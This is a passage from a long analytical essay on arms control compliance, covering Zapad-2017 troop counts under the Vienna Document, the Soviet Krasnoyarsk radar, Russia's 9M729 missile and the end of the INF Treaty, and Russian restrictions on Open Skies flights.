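Under the Stockholm rules, 34 other states could each send two observers to the single exercise, or 68 people in total, but nobody has a right to observe the four smaller ones. The lower Vienna threshold helps, because other governments learn that four exercises are coming and may notice that they are close together in place and time. But the same government could avoid that threshold too by splitting the troops into five exercises of 8,000, which require no notice.

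Other states could still request an inspection. Inspectors can estimate how many soldiers are in a field, but they have much more difficulty establishing who commands the soldiers in the next field, because that depends on orders and radio links the host controls.

### Separate exercises with a common plan

According to *Zapad-2017* (2017), from the Royal United Services Institute in London, Russia presented its autumn 2009 exercises, Osen-2009 ("Autumn 2009"), as three separate exercises named Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz. After the Zapad-2017 exercise, the American defense website War on the Rocks reported that Russia had done much the same in its last three annual exercises, holding drills at the same time and close to one another while saying they came under different commands.

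The Russian argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. RUSI objects that the exercises belonged to a single plan, but the rule concerns a single operational command. Every large army plans its training year as a whole. Russia's military districts have their own commanders, and exercises as far apart as the Caucasus and the Baltic could plausibly have been run separately. NATO grouped its own Cold War exercises under the name Autumn Forge without treating them as one maneuver. Russia may therefore have kept to the letter of the rule in some years, though outsiders could not check whether the commands were really separate.

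Kavkaz-2016 is harder to defend, at least on RUSI's figures. Russia announced 12,500 troops and, according to RUSI, later put the number at 222,000. The second figure is so large that it probably includes everyone who took part in any related activity over a long period, while the rule covers only troops engaged at the same time. But even a small fraction of 222,000 would have exceeded the threshold.

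### Zapad-2017

Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, held from 14 to 20 September 2017. That was 300 short of the number that would have required them to invite observers. NATO (2017) gives the breakdown as 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Belarus notified the OSCE, as its share required. Russia did not, and had no duty to if its share really was 2,500.

The day before Zapad 2017 began, the Russian army's newspaper published an interview with Colonel General Andrei Kartapolov, commander of the Western Military District. He said that troop numbers "will fully comply" with the Vienna Document, according to UNIAN's *Russia, Belarus kick off military exercises amid tensions with West* (2017). The defense ministry called the exercise "strictly defensive". The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic War Game Zapad 2017 Has Begun* (2017) points out that with fewer than 13,000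 troops, Moscow could admit Western observers on its own terms, as a courtesy.

Western estimates were much higher but varied widely. In October, General Ben Hodges, who commanded American ground forces in Europe, put the total at more than 40,000 and accused Russia of splitting the exercise to get around the reporting rules, according to AFP's *40,000 troops in Russian war games* (2017). The Strategist, an Australian defense institute's blog, estimated about 48,000 from public information. Germany's defense minister had spoken of 100,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* said that figure seemed massively exaggerated, but called the Russian claim to have stayed below 13,000 "certainly false". Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) was more sympathetic to Moscow, and judged that Russia had kept the drills small and controlled, with a total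 almost certainly below the first Western reports.

The estimates differ largely because analysts counted different things. RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises* lists six officially announced ranges in Belarus, two in western Russia and one in the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad. War on the Rocks adds troops training elsewhere in Russia, to the north and south of Belarus, and mobilization that began well before the declared dates and continued well after them. Including all of this can bring the total to 40,000 without inflating the number of soldiers. But the rule counts only land forces in the same exercise at the same time. It excludes sailors, air crews and soldiers who went home before others arrived, so a total of 48,000 does not by itself prove a violation.

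Russia could have broken the rule even if the high estimates were wrong, since another 300 soldiers in the same exercise would have been enough. Given that margin and the activity around the declared area, the official figure was probably false, though RUSI went no further than calling it a possible violation. Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military, argued in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment that "obsessive focus on the actual numbers" drew attention away from what the troops were practicing, and he regarded Russian misreporting as nothing new. The figure of 100,000 gave Russian media an easy example of Western exaggeration and made the better-founded complaint about the official figure of 12,700 easier to dismiss.

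### Exercises without warning

Russia could also avoid giving prior notice without understating its numbers, by using the exception for surprise exercises. In late February 2014, as Russian soldiers were taking control of Crimea, President Vladimir Putin ordered a readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. Officials said it had nothing to do with Ukraine. Armies do need such tests, and the Vienna Document does not clearly limit their size, because its limits on very large exercises apply to those that require prior notice. In the first days, neighbors could not know whether the troops would return to their bases.

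NATO countries also held more short-notice exercises in the following years, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, which cites the German researcher Wolfgang Zellner on the shift from cooperation to mutual deterrence. A 2022 analysis from the Moscow think tank PIR Center recommended that Russia be more open about its readiness checks and allow full observation of some major exercises. Russia could have done both without amending the Vienna Document.

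### Why the numbers stayed where they were

The weaknesses were known in Vienna by 2010. An OSCE article published that year explains that the thresholds dated from a time when only a division or an army corps seemed significant. Armies had since become smaller, and most exercises no longer reached the numbers in the document. The troop build-ups before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia did not oblige anyone to invite observers. Governments also tended to use up a country's three inspections early in the year, leaving none for the large exercises that Russia usually held in the autumn. The article suggested setting the thresholds at a reinforced brigade, or a few thousand soldiers.

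That change would have made splitting more awkward. With a threshold of 5,000, a government would have to divide 40,000 troops into at least nine exercises under nine commanders, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence. The change would not have addressed surprise exercises.

All the participating states have to agree to any revision of the Vienna Document. The 2011 edition was the first since 1999, and although the OSCE presented it as the start of further updating, it left the main thresholds unchanged. Around 2016 Western governments and others proposed lower thresholds, more inspections and independent fact-finding missions. Russia objected, and by late 2020 it argued that Europe needed a broader arms control agreement first. In 2021 members held a special meeting on reissuing the document. The OSCE's *Journal of the 990th Special Plenary Meeting* lists separate statements from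 Britain, the United States, Canada, the European Union, France and Russia, and the 2011 text is still the latest.

Russia had aims beyond obstruction, if the PIR Center's list of Russian interests is a fair guide. It wanted information on forces that rotate through other countries, measures covering navies, and inspections of American missile defense bases in Europe. NATO had been rotating troops through the countries next to Russia and is stronger at sea, while Russia holds its big exercises on its own land. Lowering the threshold only for land forces would therefore have revealed more about Russia's activities than about the NATO activities that worried Russia. This gave the two sides a possible basis for a trade, but by then they were hardly talking to each other.

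Russia confirmed in March 2023 that it had stopped supplying its yearly data. Without that data, other governments had no current official list of Russian units to compare with those that appeared at an exercise.

### Zapad-2025 and after

By July 2025 Sokov was describing the Vienna Document as "practically inoperative". In September Russia and Belarus held Zapad-2025. Belarus had first planned for about 13,000 troops on its territory but cut the number to around 7,000, below the notification threshold. It still invited foreign observers, and American officers came. At a Russian training ground during the exercise, Putin said that 100,000 troops were taking part across both countries. In 2017 Western officials had struggled to show that the total was above 13,000. Putin's willingness to volunteer a much higher figure in 2025 suggests that Moscow no longer saw much need to appear to be under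 that limit.

Belarus's invitation shows that a government can choose to be open about its exercises without a working agreement, as Belarus did while trying to improve its relations with Washington. The other participating states cannot count on another such invitation, and they got no comparable access to the exercises inside Russia.

In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, head of the Russian delegation at the Vienna arms control talks, ruled out discussing conventional weapons with the West until it addresses what Moscow calls the root causes of the security crisis, according to *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. A day later Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) reported that she also doubted whether the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control system,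 including checking compliance.

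## Violations found but not put right: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the INF Treaty

NATO never established how many soldiers took part in Zapad-2017. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was easier to verify. It filled two enormous buildings, and once an American satellite had photographed them, nobody could dispute where they stood or which way they faced. Even so, Moscow took six years to agree to tear the radar down. Decades later, the United States caught Russia testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. This time Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended.

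### Why the position of a radar mattered

The ABM Treaty deliberately left the United States and the Soviet Union exposed to each other's nuclear missiles. A country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, and the rival would probably build more missiles to get through. The treaty therefore let each side defend only one small area, with at most 100 interceptors in place.

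Reagan (1987) noted in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* that the ABM Treaty did not limit how many interceptors a country could build and store. A government could therefore stockpile them and deploy them later. The large radars that track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them take years to build and are visible from space, so the negotiators restricted the radars instead. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State George Shultz told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1988 that this restriction was "a sort of insurance policy" against a sudden breakout from the treaty.

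Both sides also wanted early-warning radars, to detect an attack in time to react. Large phased-array radars steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, so they can give early warning and may also be able to help direct a defense. The treaty separated the two uses by location. Article VI(b) allows each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as Nitze and Timbie quoted it for Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. A coastal radar facing the sea can detect incoming missiles, but it cannot follow warheads as they fall on the country behind it.

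This rule was easy to check by satellite, but the treaty let each side put large radars anywhere if they were for tracking objects in space or monitoring the other side's compliance. In *Krasnoyarsk and other Favorites*, a telegram from the American delegation in Geneva, Edward Ifft (1988) complained that the two sides had not agreed in 1972 on how to tell these types of radar apart. Whether an inland radar was legal could therefore depend on what its owner said it was for.

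### The Soviet explanation

An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, several years after construction had begun. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the late detection to cloud and the long northern nights. The site was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, which was with Mongolia, and the radar faced northeast across Soviet territory. Gertz's *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (1985), which drew on a leaked secret report, described the radar as closing the last gap in the Soviet Union's coverage against missile attack.

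The two governments discussed the radar that year in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet side to stop building until they had settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis answered that a radar in that place, facing that way, could not follow the launch or landing of Soviet manned spacecraft. He also made a point that was harder to answer, that it looked like other radars the Soviet side had itself identified to the commission as early-warning radars.

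Soviet officials privately agreed with Ellis. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote a reference note in December 1986 that the National Security Archive later published. He wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward to cover the northeast. He also noted that the Americans disputed Moscow's "numerous explanations" about space.

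The commission met twice a year, in confidence, and got nowhere on Krasnoyarsk, though it had done better on smaller matters. In 1979 the Carter administration told the Senate that the Soviets had either stopped or satisfactorily explained every activity it had raised there. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, thought the Carter administration had accepted violations. He called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said that the problem was now violations. He was probably too harsh about the earlier cases, but he had a point about Krasnoyarsk. While the commission could clear up misunderstandings, Starodubov's government knew it had broken the rule, and nobody on the commission had the power to overrule its denial.

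The Reagan administration did not agree on how to respond to the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted Moscow to clear up old charges before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Reagan kept reporting the violation to Congress and stayed in the ABM Treaty. In 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call for the radar's dismantling, and the House voted 416 to 0 to declare it a violation.

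### The congressmen's visit

On 5 September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional aides and two scientists spend four hours at the Krasnoyarsk site. They were the first Westerners to go there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They reported that the construction was shoddy, at least two years from completion and not reinforced against a nuclear blast. They doubted that the radar could ever serve a missile defense, and concluded that it did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time".

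The congressional delegation gathered useful evidence but reached the wrong conclusion. It asked whether the radar could direct a defense, but Article VI(b) restricts where an early-warning radar stands and which way it faces, and the visit confirmed both facts. The delegation's finding of no violation "at this time" made some sense, since the treaty banned deploying such a radar and this one was unfinished. But the rule was meant to give advance warning of a missile defense, which it can't do if a violation begins only when someone switches the radar on.

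Washington was right that the radar was a breach but probably wrong about its purpose. Reagan's officials feared that it would manage a nationwide missile defense, and in July 1988 twenty senators told the president that building inland gave Moscow at least six minutes less warning, which they took as a sign that early warning was not the aim. The choice of site can also be explained by money. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the American arms control analyst Michael Krepon retells an account by two former Soviet officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They say a legal site, such as Norilsk in the far north, meant brutal weather and no infrastructure, so after much debate Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the cheaper place and a cover story. Their account fits the cheap concrete and unprotected building better than the American theory does.

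### Moscow's falling price

By late 1987 Soviet leaders were looking to settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute in return for concessions. Much of what they asked for concerned Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defenses based partly in space, which they hoped the ABM Treaty would restrain.

| Date | What Moscow would do | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Stop construction for a year | Nothing |
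| November 1987, in an internal memorandum | Mothball the radar, or as a last resort dismantle its equipment | Mothballing of American radars in Greenland and Britain, or a ten-year promise by both sides not to leave the ABM Treaty |
| August 1988 | Tear the radar down, an offer its negotiator then said he had no authority to make | A joint statement about the treaty |
| September 1988 | Turn it into an international space research center | Nothing, though dismantling still depended on a promise not to leave the treaty |
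| September 1989 | Dismantle it | Nothing |

The National Security Archive's memorandum *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* bears the names of six senior officials, including Shevardnadze and the head of the KGB. They proposed using a breach of the treaty to keep the United States bound by it.

The Soviet complaint about the American radars was serious. The United States was putting large phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both outside American territory. Washington answered that it had had early-warning radars at both places in 1972 and that the treaty allowed it to modernize them. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, replied that none of the old ones had been phased-array radars. The treaty did not make clear whether a new kind of radar on an old site counted as modernization. When Shevardnadze asked to send experts to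 Thule, Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say". That sounds high-handed, but both sides already knew what was at Thule and disagreed about what the treaty allowed.

The Reagan administration argued over whether to call Krasnoyarsk a "material breach", which under international law would have let the United States suspend part or all of the ABM Treaty. Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, set out the choice for the president in July 1988 in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. No agency wanted to suspend anything, and opponents of the label warned that using it and then doing nothing would look weak. Under both options, Washington would tell Moscow that there would be no START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviets corrected the violation.

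The five-yearly review of the ABM Treaty failed that August. Ifft reported that some members of the American delegation were "full of undisguised glee" about it. He feared that Soviet officials did not grasp how angry Washington was. One of them, Yuri Roslyakov, had told him over the summer that the radar was a "stupid mistake", that those responsible were dead and that no solution should humiliate Mikhail Gorbachev. Karpov told the Americans that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

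The space center Shevardnadze proposed might have left the radar largely intact. Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to judge any offer by whether it restored the years of warning the ABM Treaty had been meant to provide. By that test, the antennas and the buildings that held them had to go, but the power supply could perhaps stay. Shultz told Shevardnadze that a science center would be fine if no part of the radar remained.

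In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported that dismantling had only just begun in May 1990.

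### Why Gorbachev gave way

The evidence barely changed between 1983 and 1989. The first satellite pictures had shown the radar's site and the direction of its antenna, and nothing learned later mattered as much to the legal case. But by 1989 the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States would not sign one while the radar stood. Krepon thinks this was decisive.

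American firmness was only part of the reason the Soviet Union gave up the radar. When Shevardnadze discussed it with Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming in September 1989, he also dropped the demand that a strategic arms treaty depend on limits to American missile defenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. Gorbachev was clearing away several obstacles at once. The radar was also easy to give up because it had never worked. Ustinov, who had pushed for it, had died in 1984, so Gorbachev could disown the decision to build it without blaming himself.

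Washington had also been selective about linkage. Reagan sent Congress his report on Soviet violations on 2 December 1987 and signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union six days later.

### Inspections with an end date

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union and the United States had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

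For the first time, each side's inspectors worked at the other's missile bases. They began by counting the missiles, then watched crews blow them up, burn their stages or cut them in half. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year in the first three years. Each could also keep monitors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

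Under the treaty, the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated, but the ban itself had no end date. From then on, each side could check compliance only with satellites and other intelligence.

Even if inspections had continued, inspectors could visit only places that the treaty designated, so they could not have reached a new missile at another factory. An inspector who did see one could not have told its range from the outside. The United States found the violation without inspections. Their end probably did more harm later, when the two sides needed an agreed way to examine a suspect missile and no longer had one.

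### Two legal-looking tests

Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of Russia's violation of the INF Treaty in November 2018. He said Russia had begun secretly developing the 9M729 missile, probably by the mid-2000s, and had finished flight-testing it by 2015.

Russia's tests took advantage of an exception in the INF Treaty, which let the parties test missiles meant for ships or aircraft on land, where testing is cheaper and data is easier to collect, if they used a fixed launcher reserved for testing. In Coats's account, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers, which on its own looked like a test of a legal short-range weapon. Together, the two tests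 showed that Russia had a missile that could fly beyond 500 kilometers and be launched from a truck.

The short flights did not make the missile legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel, however far it flew in tests. If one missile of a type was banned, all missiles of that type were.

The scheme also helps explain why the accusation came so slowly. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service report, dates the first tests to 2008. Administration officials told Congress of their concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and made them public in July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, the responsible State Department official, testified that analysts had at first assumed that the missile was for ships or aircraft and learned only later in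 the test series that it was ground-launched. Two Republican senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. Gottemoeller's explanation fits the testing method, but it does not explain why the administration waited more than a year after telling Congress to raise the matter with Moscow.

### Charge, denial and exit

For three years the United States accused Russia without naming the missile in public, while Russia complained that it had received no details. Outside experts guessed at other weapons, including the RS-26 ballistic missile. The State Department said in 2017 that it had given Russia the names of the companies involved, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. Russia had already deployed the first units in December 2016, and an American general confirmed this to Congress in March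 2017.

In late 2017 Washington published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly 500 kilometers. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometers.

Outsiders cannot fully check the American case, since it depends on secret evidence that the same missile flew in both kinds of test, but the reaction of allies lends it some support. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was the "most plausible" assessment. That December the foreign ministers of all the member countries accepted the charge outright, and in January 2019 Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said Russia should destroy the missile. Germany very much wanted to keep the treaty and had little reason to repeat a weak accusation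 against Russia.

President Donald Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to show the 9M729 and demonstrate that its range was within the treaty's limit if the Americans demonstrated that their missile defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

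Eight days later Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. Officers said the missile was slightly longer than a similar, legal one because it held a bigger warhead and guidance system. No NATO country sent anyone. They had good reason to stay away, because visitors could see the length of the closed canister but not how much fuel the missile held. They would have learned more from measuring the fuel tank and weighing the missile. Andrea Thompson, the American undersecretary responsible, ruled out any inspection, saying it could not confirm how far the missile flies. That was true of a static display, but a proper technical examination could have narrowed the estimate of its range considerably, so Washington gave up a chance to test Russia's claim.

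Both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended on 2 August. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible".

### Russia's counter-charges

Russia also accused the United States of violations. Its weakest accusation was that the United States tested its defenses against target missiles, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometers. The treaty covered missiles that a country had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, but the targets had never carried a warhead. The treaty also expressly allowed old rocket stages in research.

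The charge that American armed drones violated the INF Treaty was stronger than American officials admitted. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift, and it banned ground-launched ones that deliver weapons. A Predator that takes off from a runway and fires at a target comes close to that description. American officials answered that drones are remotely piloted aircraft that return to base, unlike missiles. The American reading is the sensible one, because nobody in 1987 was trying to ban such aircraft, but the definition does not mention whether the vehicle returns. The two sides should have agreed on a clarification.

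Russia's best complaint was about Aegis Ashore, the American missile defense site in Romania that became operational in May 2016. Its interceptors sit in Mk-41 launchers, which American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles with ranges well over 500 kilometers. The United States said that the land version lacked the software and hardware to launch a Tomahawk. The treaty covered only launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, and the United States had never fired such a missile from Aegis Ashore, so there was no violation. But satellite photographs could not show what software the launchers had. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that earlier arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, while the INF Treaty did not, and suggested that Washington might take extra steps to reassure Moscow.

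On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41 launcher, and it flew more than 500 kilometers. The Pentagon said that the system tested was not Aegis Ashore. The test does not show that the Aegis Ashore site in Romania broke the treaty, but it does show that Russian officers had a basis for worrying about land-based Mk-41 launchers.

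### Did anyone use the commission?

Sokov's complaint that Washington and Moscow failed to use the INF Treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, is true of the years that mattered most. The commission met in 2000 and not again until November 2016, although either side could call a meeting and the other had to come. The United States raised the missile in ordinary diplomatic talks for three years and called a commission meeting only when it feared that deployment was close. The first Russian units received the missile the next month.

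But the commission did meet, in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016 and again from 12 to 14 December 2017. Delegations from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended the first meeting. The governments reported no progress from either meeting, though after the second they issued a statement that the treaty was important. By then Russia had deployed the weapon, and settling the dispute would have meant admitting to years of deception.

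An earlier meeting might have helped settle the real ambiguities about the drones and the launchers, but it would have been less likely to save the INF Treaty. The ABM Treaty's commission had the Krasnoyarsk radar on its agenda from 1983 and never resolved the issue.

### Who wanted to leave

Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, attribute the collapse instead to changes in the world that led both governments to doubt the treaty. In the late 1980s only eight countries could make missiles with ranges above 300 kilometers. By 2014, according to a Russian deputy defense minister, almost 30 had intermediate-range missiles, most of them near Russia. The treaty bound none of them. In 2007 Moscow tried, with American support, to persuade other countries to join the treaty or give up such missiles voluntarily. When that failed, Anderson and Nelson write, the Kremlin decided to break the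 treaty in secret. The decision may have come earlier, though, since Coats dated the missile's development to the mid-2000s.

There is good evidence that Russia wanted to leave the INF Treaty. Robert Gates, a former American defense secretary, recalled that his Russian counterpart told him so in 2007, citing Iran, Pakistan and China. Trump also cited China as a reason to leave. The day after the treaty ended, his defense secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put missiles of the kind it had banned in Asia.

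Washington turned against the treaty late, though. The Obama administration wanted to keep it, and as late as December 2017 the Trump administration was calling it a pillar of international security. Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, had said that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. China had been building missiles of the kind the treaty banned throughout this period. Without the 9M729 violation, anyone who wanted to leave would have had to argue for abandoning a treaty that Russia was keeping, and much of Congress and all the NATO allies would probably have objected.

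Concern about China also does not explain why Russia violated the treaty instead of withdrawing. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. By staying in, Russia could develop its missile while the United States remained bound, and avoid the blame for ending the treaty. Krepon guesses that the Russian General Staff simply wanted back what Gorbachev had given away.

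Gorbachev had more to gain from correcting a violation in 1989 than Putin did later. Gorbachev wanted START and could not have it while the radar stood, whereas no treaty that Putin badly wanted depended on giving up the 9M729. In December 2017 the United States responded with sanctions on the companies that made the missile and research on an American equivalent, both of which Russia could tolerate. Putin had also led Russia for nearly the whole life of the program, so he could not blame a dead minister, as Gorbachev could. And he would have had to give up a working weapon, with several battalions already deployed.

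### After the treaty

When the treaty ended, Putin said Russia would not deploy missiles of this class in any region unless the United States did so first. Washington and its allies gave the promise little weight because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Moscow no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American missile deployments in Europe and Asia. By then the American army had deployed to the Philippines a launcher that can fire Tomahawks.

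That October, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Another Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since August and two in 2022. A military source said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine made these claims while at war with Russia, but Reuters also described debris from a strike that was marked with the missile's designation. If the distance is right, the missile flew at least two and a half times as far as Ryabkov had said it could.

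## Restrictions, retaliation and exit: the Open Skies Treaty

In May 2020, less than ten months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. Washington again cited Russian violations. Russia had concealed the missile at issue in the INF dispute, but it announced its restrictions on Open Skies flights, defended them in the treaty's commission and continued to accept most missions. The treaty weakened over about ten years as Russia, Georgia and the United States each withheld some access and then responded to one another's restrictions.

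### How a flight worked

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) lists the yearly quotas. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights, and Russia and Belarus, counted as one member, had the same quota. Germany, France and Britain each had to accept up to 12, and Portugal up to two. A state could fly over another only as often as the other could fly over it. NATO countries agreed not to observe one another, so Western missions went mostly to Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

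On a German mission over Russia, for example, the crew gave 72 hours' notice and arrived with the camera windows covered to prevent photography on the way in. The covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft, and Russian inspectors checked them after landing. At least 24 hours before take-off, the Germans submitted a plan with the route and altitude. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes, perhaps because of bad weather, but no change could put any part of the country out of view. Where the route crossed dangerous airspace, Russia had to name the danger and then either clear the way or offer another altitude, route or time. If the two sides still disagreed eight hours after the plan was submitted, the Germans could go home without using up one of their allotted flights.

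Russian monitors flew with the crew, usually one at each station that controlled a camera or other sensor. The plane could not circle over one spot. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, so two objects closer together than that blurred into one. The limits were 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), images at these resolutions showed military forces in general terms but not sensitive details such as electronic equipment. Members inspected each type of aircraft and its sensors before that type's first mission. The crew could not transmit anything from the air. Both sides watched the film being sealed, and any member could order copies.

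Members had flown 1,517 missions by May 2020, or more than 80 a year since 2002, according to the European Leadership Network's *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). About a third of them went over Russia and Belarus. The United States flew there 181 times, while Russia flew over the United States only 77 times, according to the German researcher Alexander Graef's figures, cited in Sokov's *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a set of questions and answers, makes the fair complaint that NATO members could share their pictures of Russia, but Russia could not get pictures of NATO countries from other members because NATO members took none of each other.

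The commission in Vienna settled some disputes. Graef (2020), in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance*, reports that in 2016 Russia lifted its altitude limits over Chechnya and the United States opened all its island territories, as Russia had repeatedly asked. In 2017 Russia said it would stop closing airspace when presidential envoys were in the area. The three disputes that the United States cited when it left the treaty were harder to resolve.

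### Five hundred kilometers over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed piece of Russia on the Baltic Sea, between Poland and Lithuania. Missions from the Kubinka airfield near Moscow could cover up to 5,500 kilometers, and the crew decided how much of that distance to fly over Kaliningrad. In the spring of 2014 a Polish mission flew about 1,500 kilometers there. The Russian Foreign Ministry says that several countries had been flying back and forth across the region since 2012, disrupting its only international airport, and that Russian appeals for restraint had failed. In June 2014 Russia limited each mission to 500 kilometers over the region.

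The treaty allows a separate limit for a detached territory only if the territory lies more than 600 kilometers from the mainland, or farther from an Open Skies airfield than 35% of the maximum flight distance, which from Kubinka would be more than 1,900 kilometers. Graef notes that Kaliningrad meets neither condition. The argument about disruption at the airport is also weak, because the treaty gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic, and the host accepted that rule by joining.

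The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that little was lost, since a 500-kilometer flight could reach any point in Kaliningrad and photograph 77% to 98% of it. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometers, so the flight would have to photograph a strip 23 to 30 kilometers wide with no overlap. The claim is roughly believable in clear weather, because Graef says the American panoramic cameras covered a strip more than 20 kilometers wide. A second article by Graef, *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (2020), describes the limit as only just below what observers needed to see the whole region.

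Even a small gap in coverage mattered under the rules, because the commission had decided in 2004 that a limit must not increase the number of flights needed to observe a country's whole territory. Observing all of Kaliningrad now took two flights. The Heritage Foundation (2020), an American think tank that supported leaving the treaty, accepted that no point in the region was closed to observers. But observers could no longer get a complete picture in a single day or go back over a place that had been under cloud. Without a single-day picture, it was harder to count vehicles across the region, because units can move between flights.

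Moscow also cited Alaska as a precedent, saying a Russian flight could photograph only 2.7% of the state. But Alaska is more than 100 times the size of Kaliningrad, which accounts for most of the difference in coverage, and the 3,000-kilometer limit on flights from Alaska's Open Skies airfield is in the original treaty, which Russia signed.

In February 2020 Russia allowed an American, Estonian and Lithuanian mission to fly 505 kilometers over Kaliningrad. The American ambassador to the OSCE called the flight "very cooperative". But Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said in May that the flight didn't change the basic point that Russia treated its obligations as guidelines, according to *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020).

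### The strip beside Georgia, and a lost year

After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From May 2010 it refused flights within ten kilometers of them, citing the treaty's ban on flying that close to a non-member country. No other member accepted this, because the others consider both regions part of Georgia, which is a member.

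The disputed area was about 0.02% of Russia, by the Foreign Ministry's figure. Both Graef and the ministry note that a plane flying outside the strip can photograph the ground inside it, given enough altitude and good weather. The restriction therefore hid almost nothing. It mattered politically because any government that accepted it would have been treating the two regions as countries.

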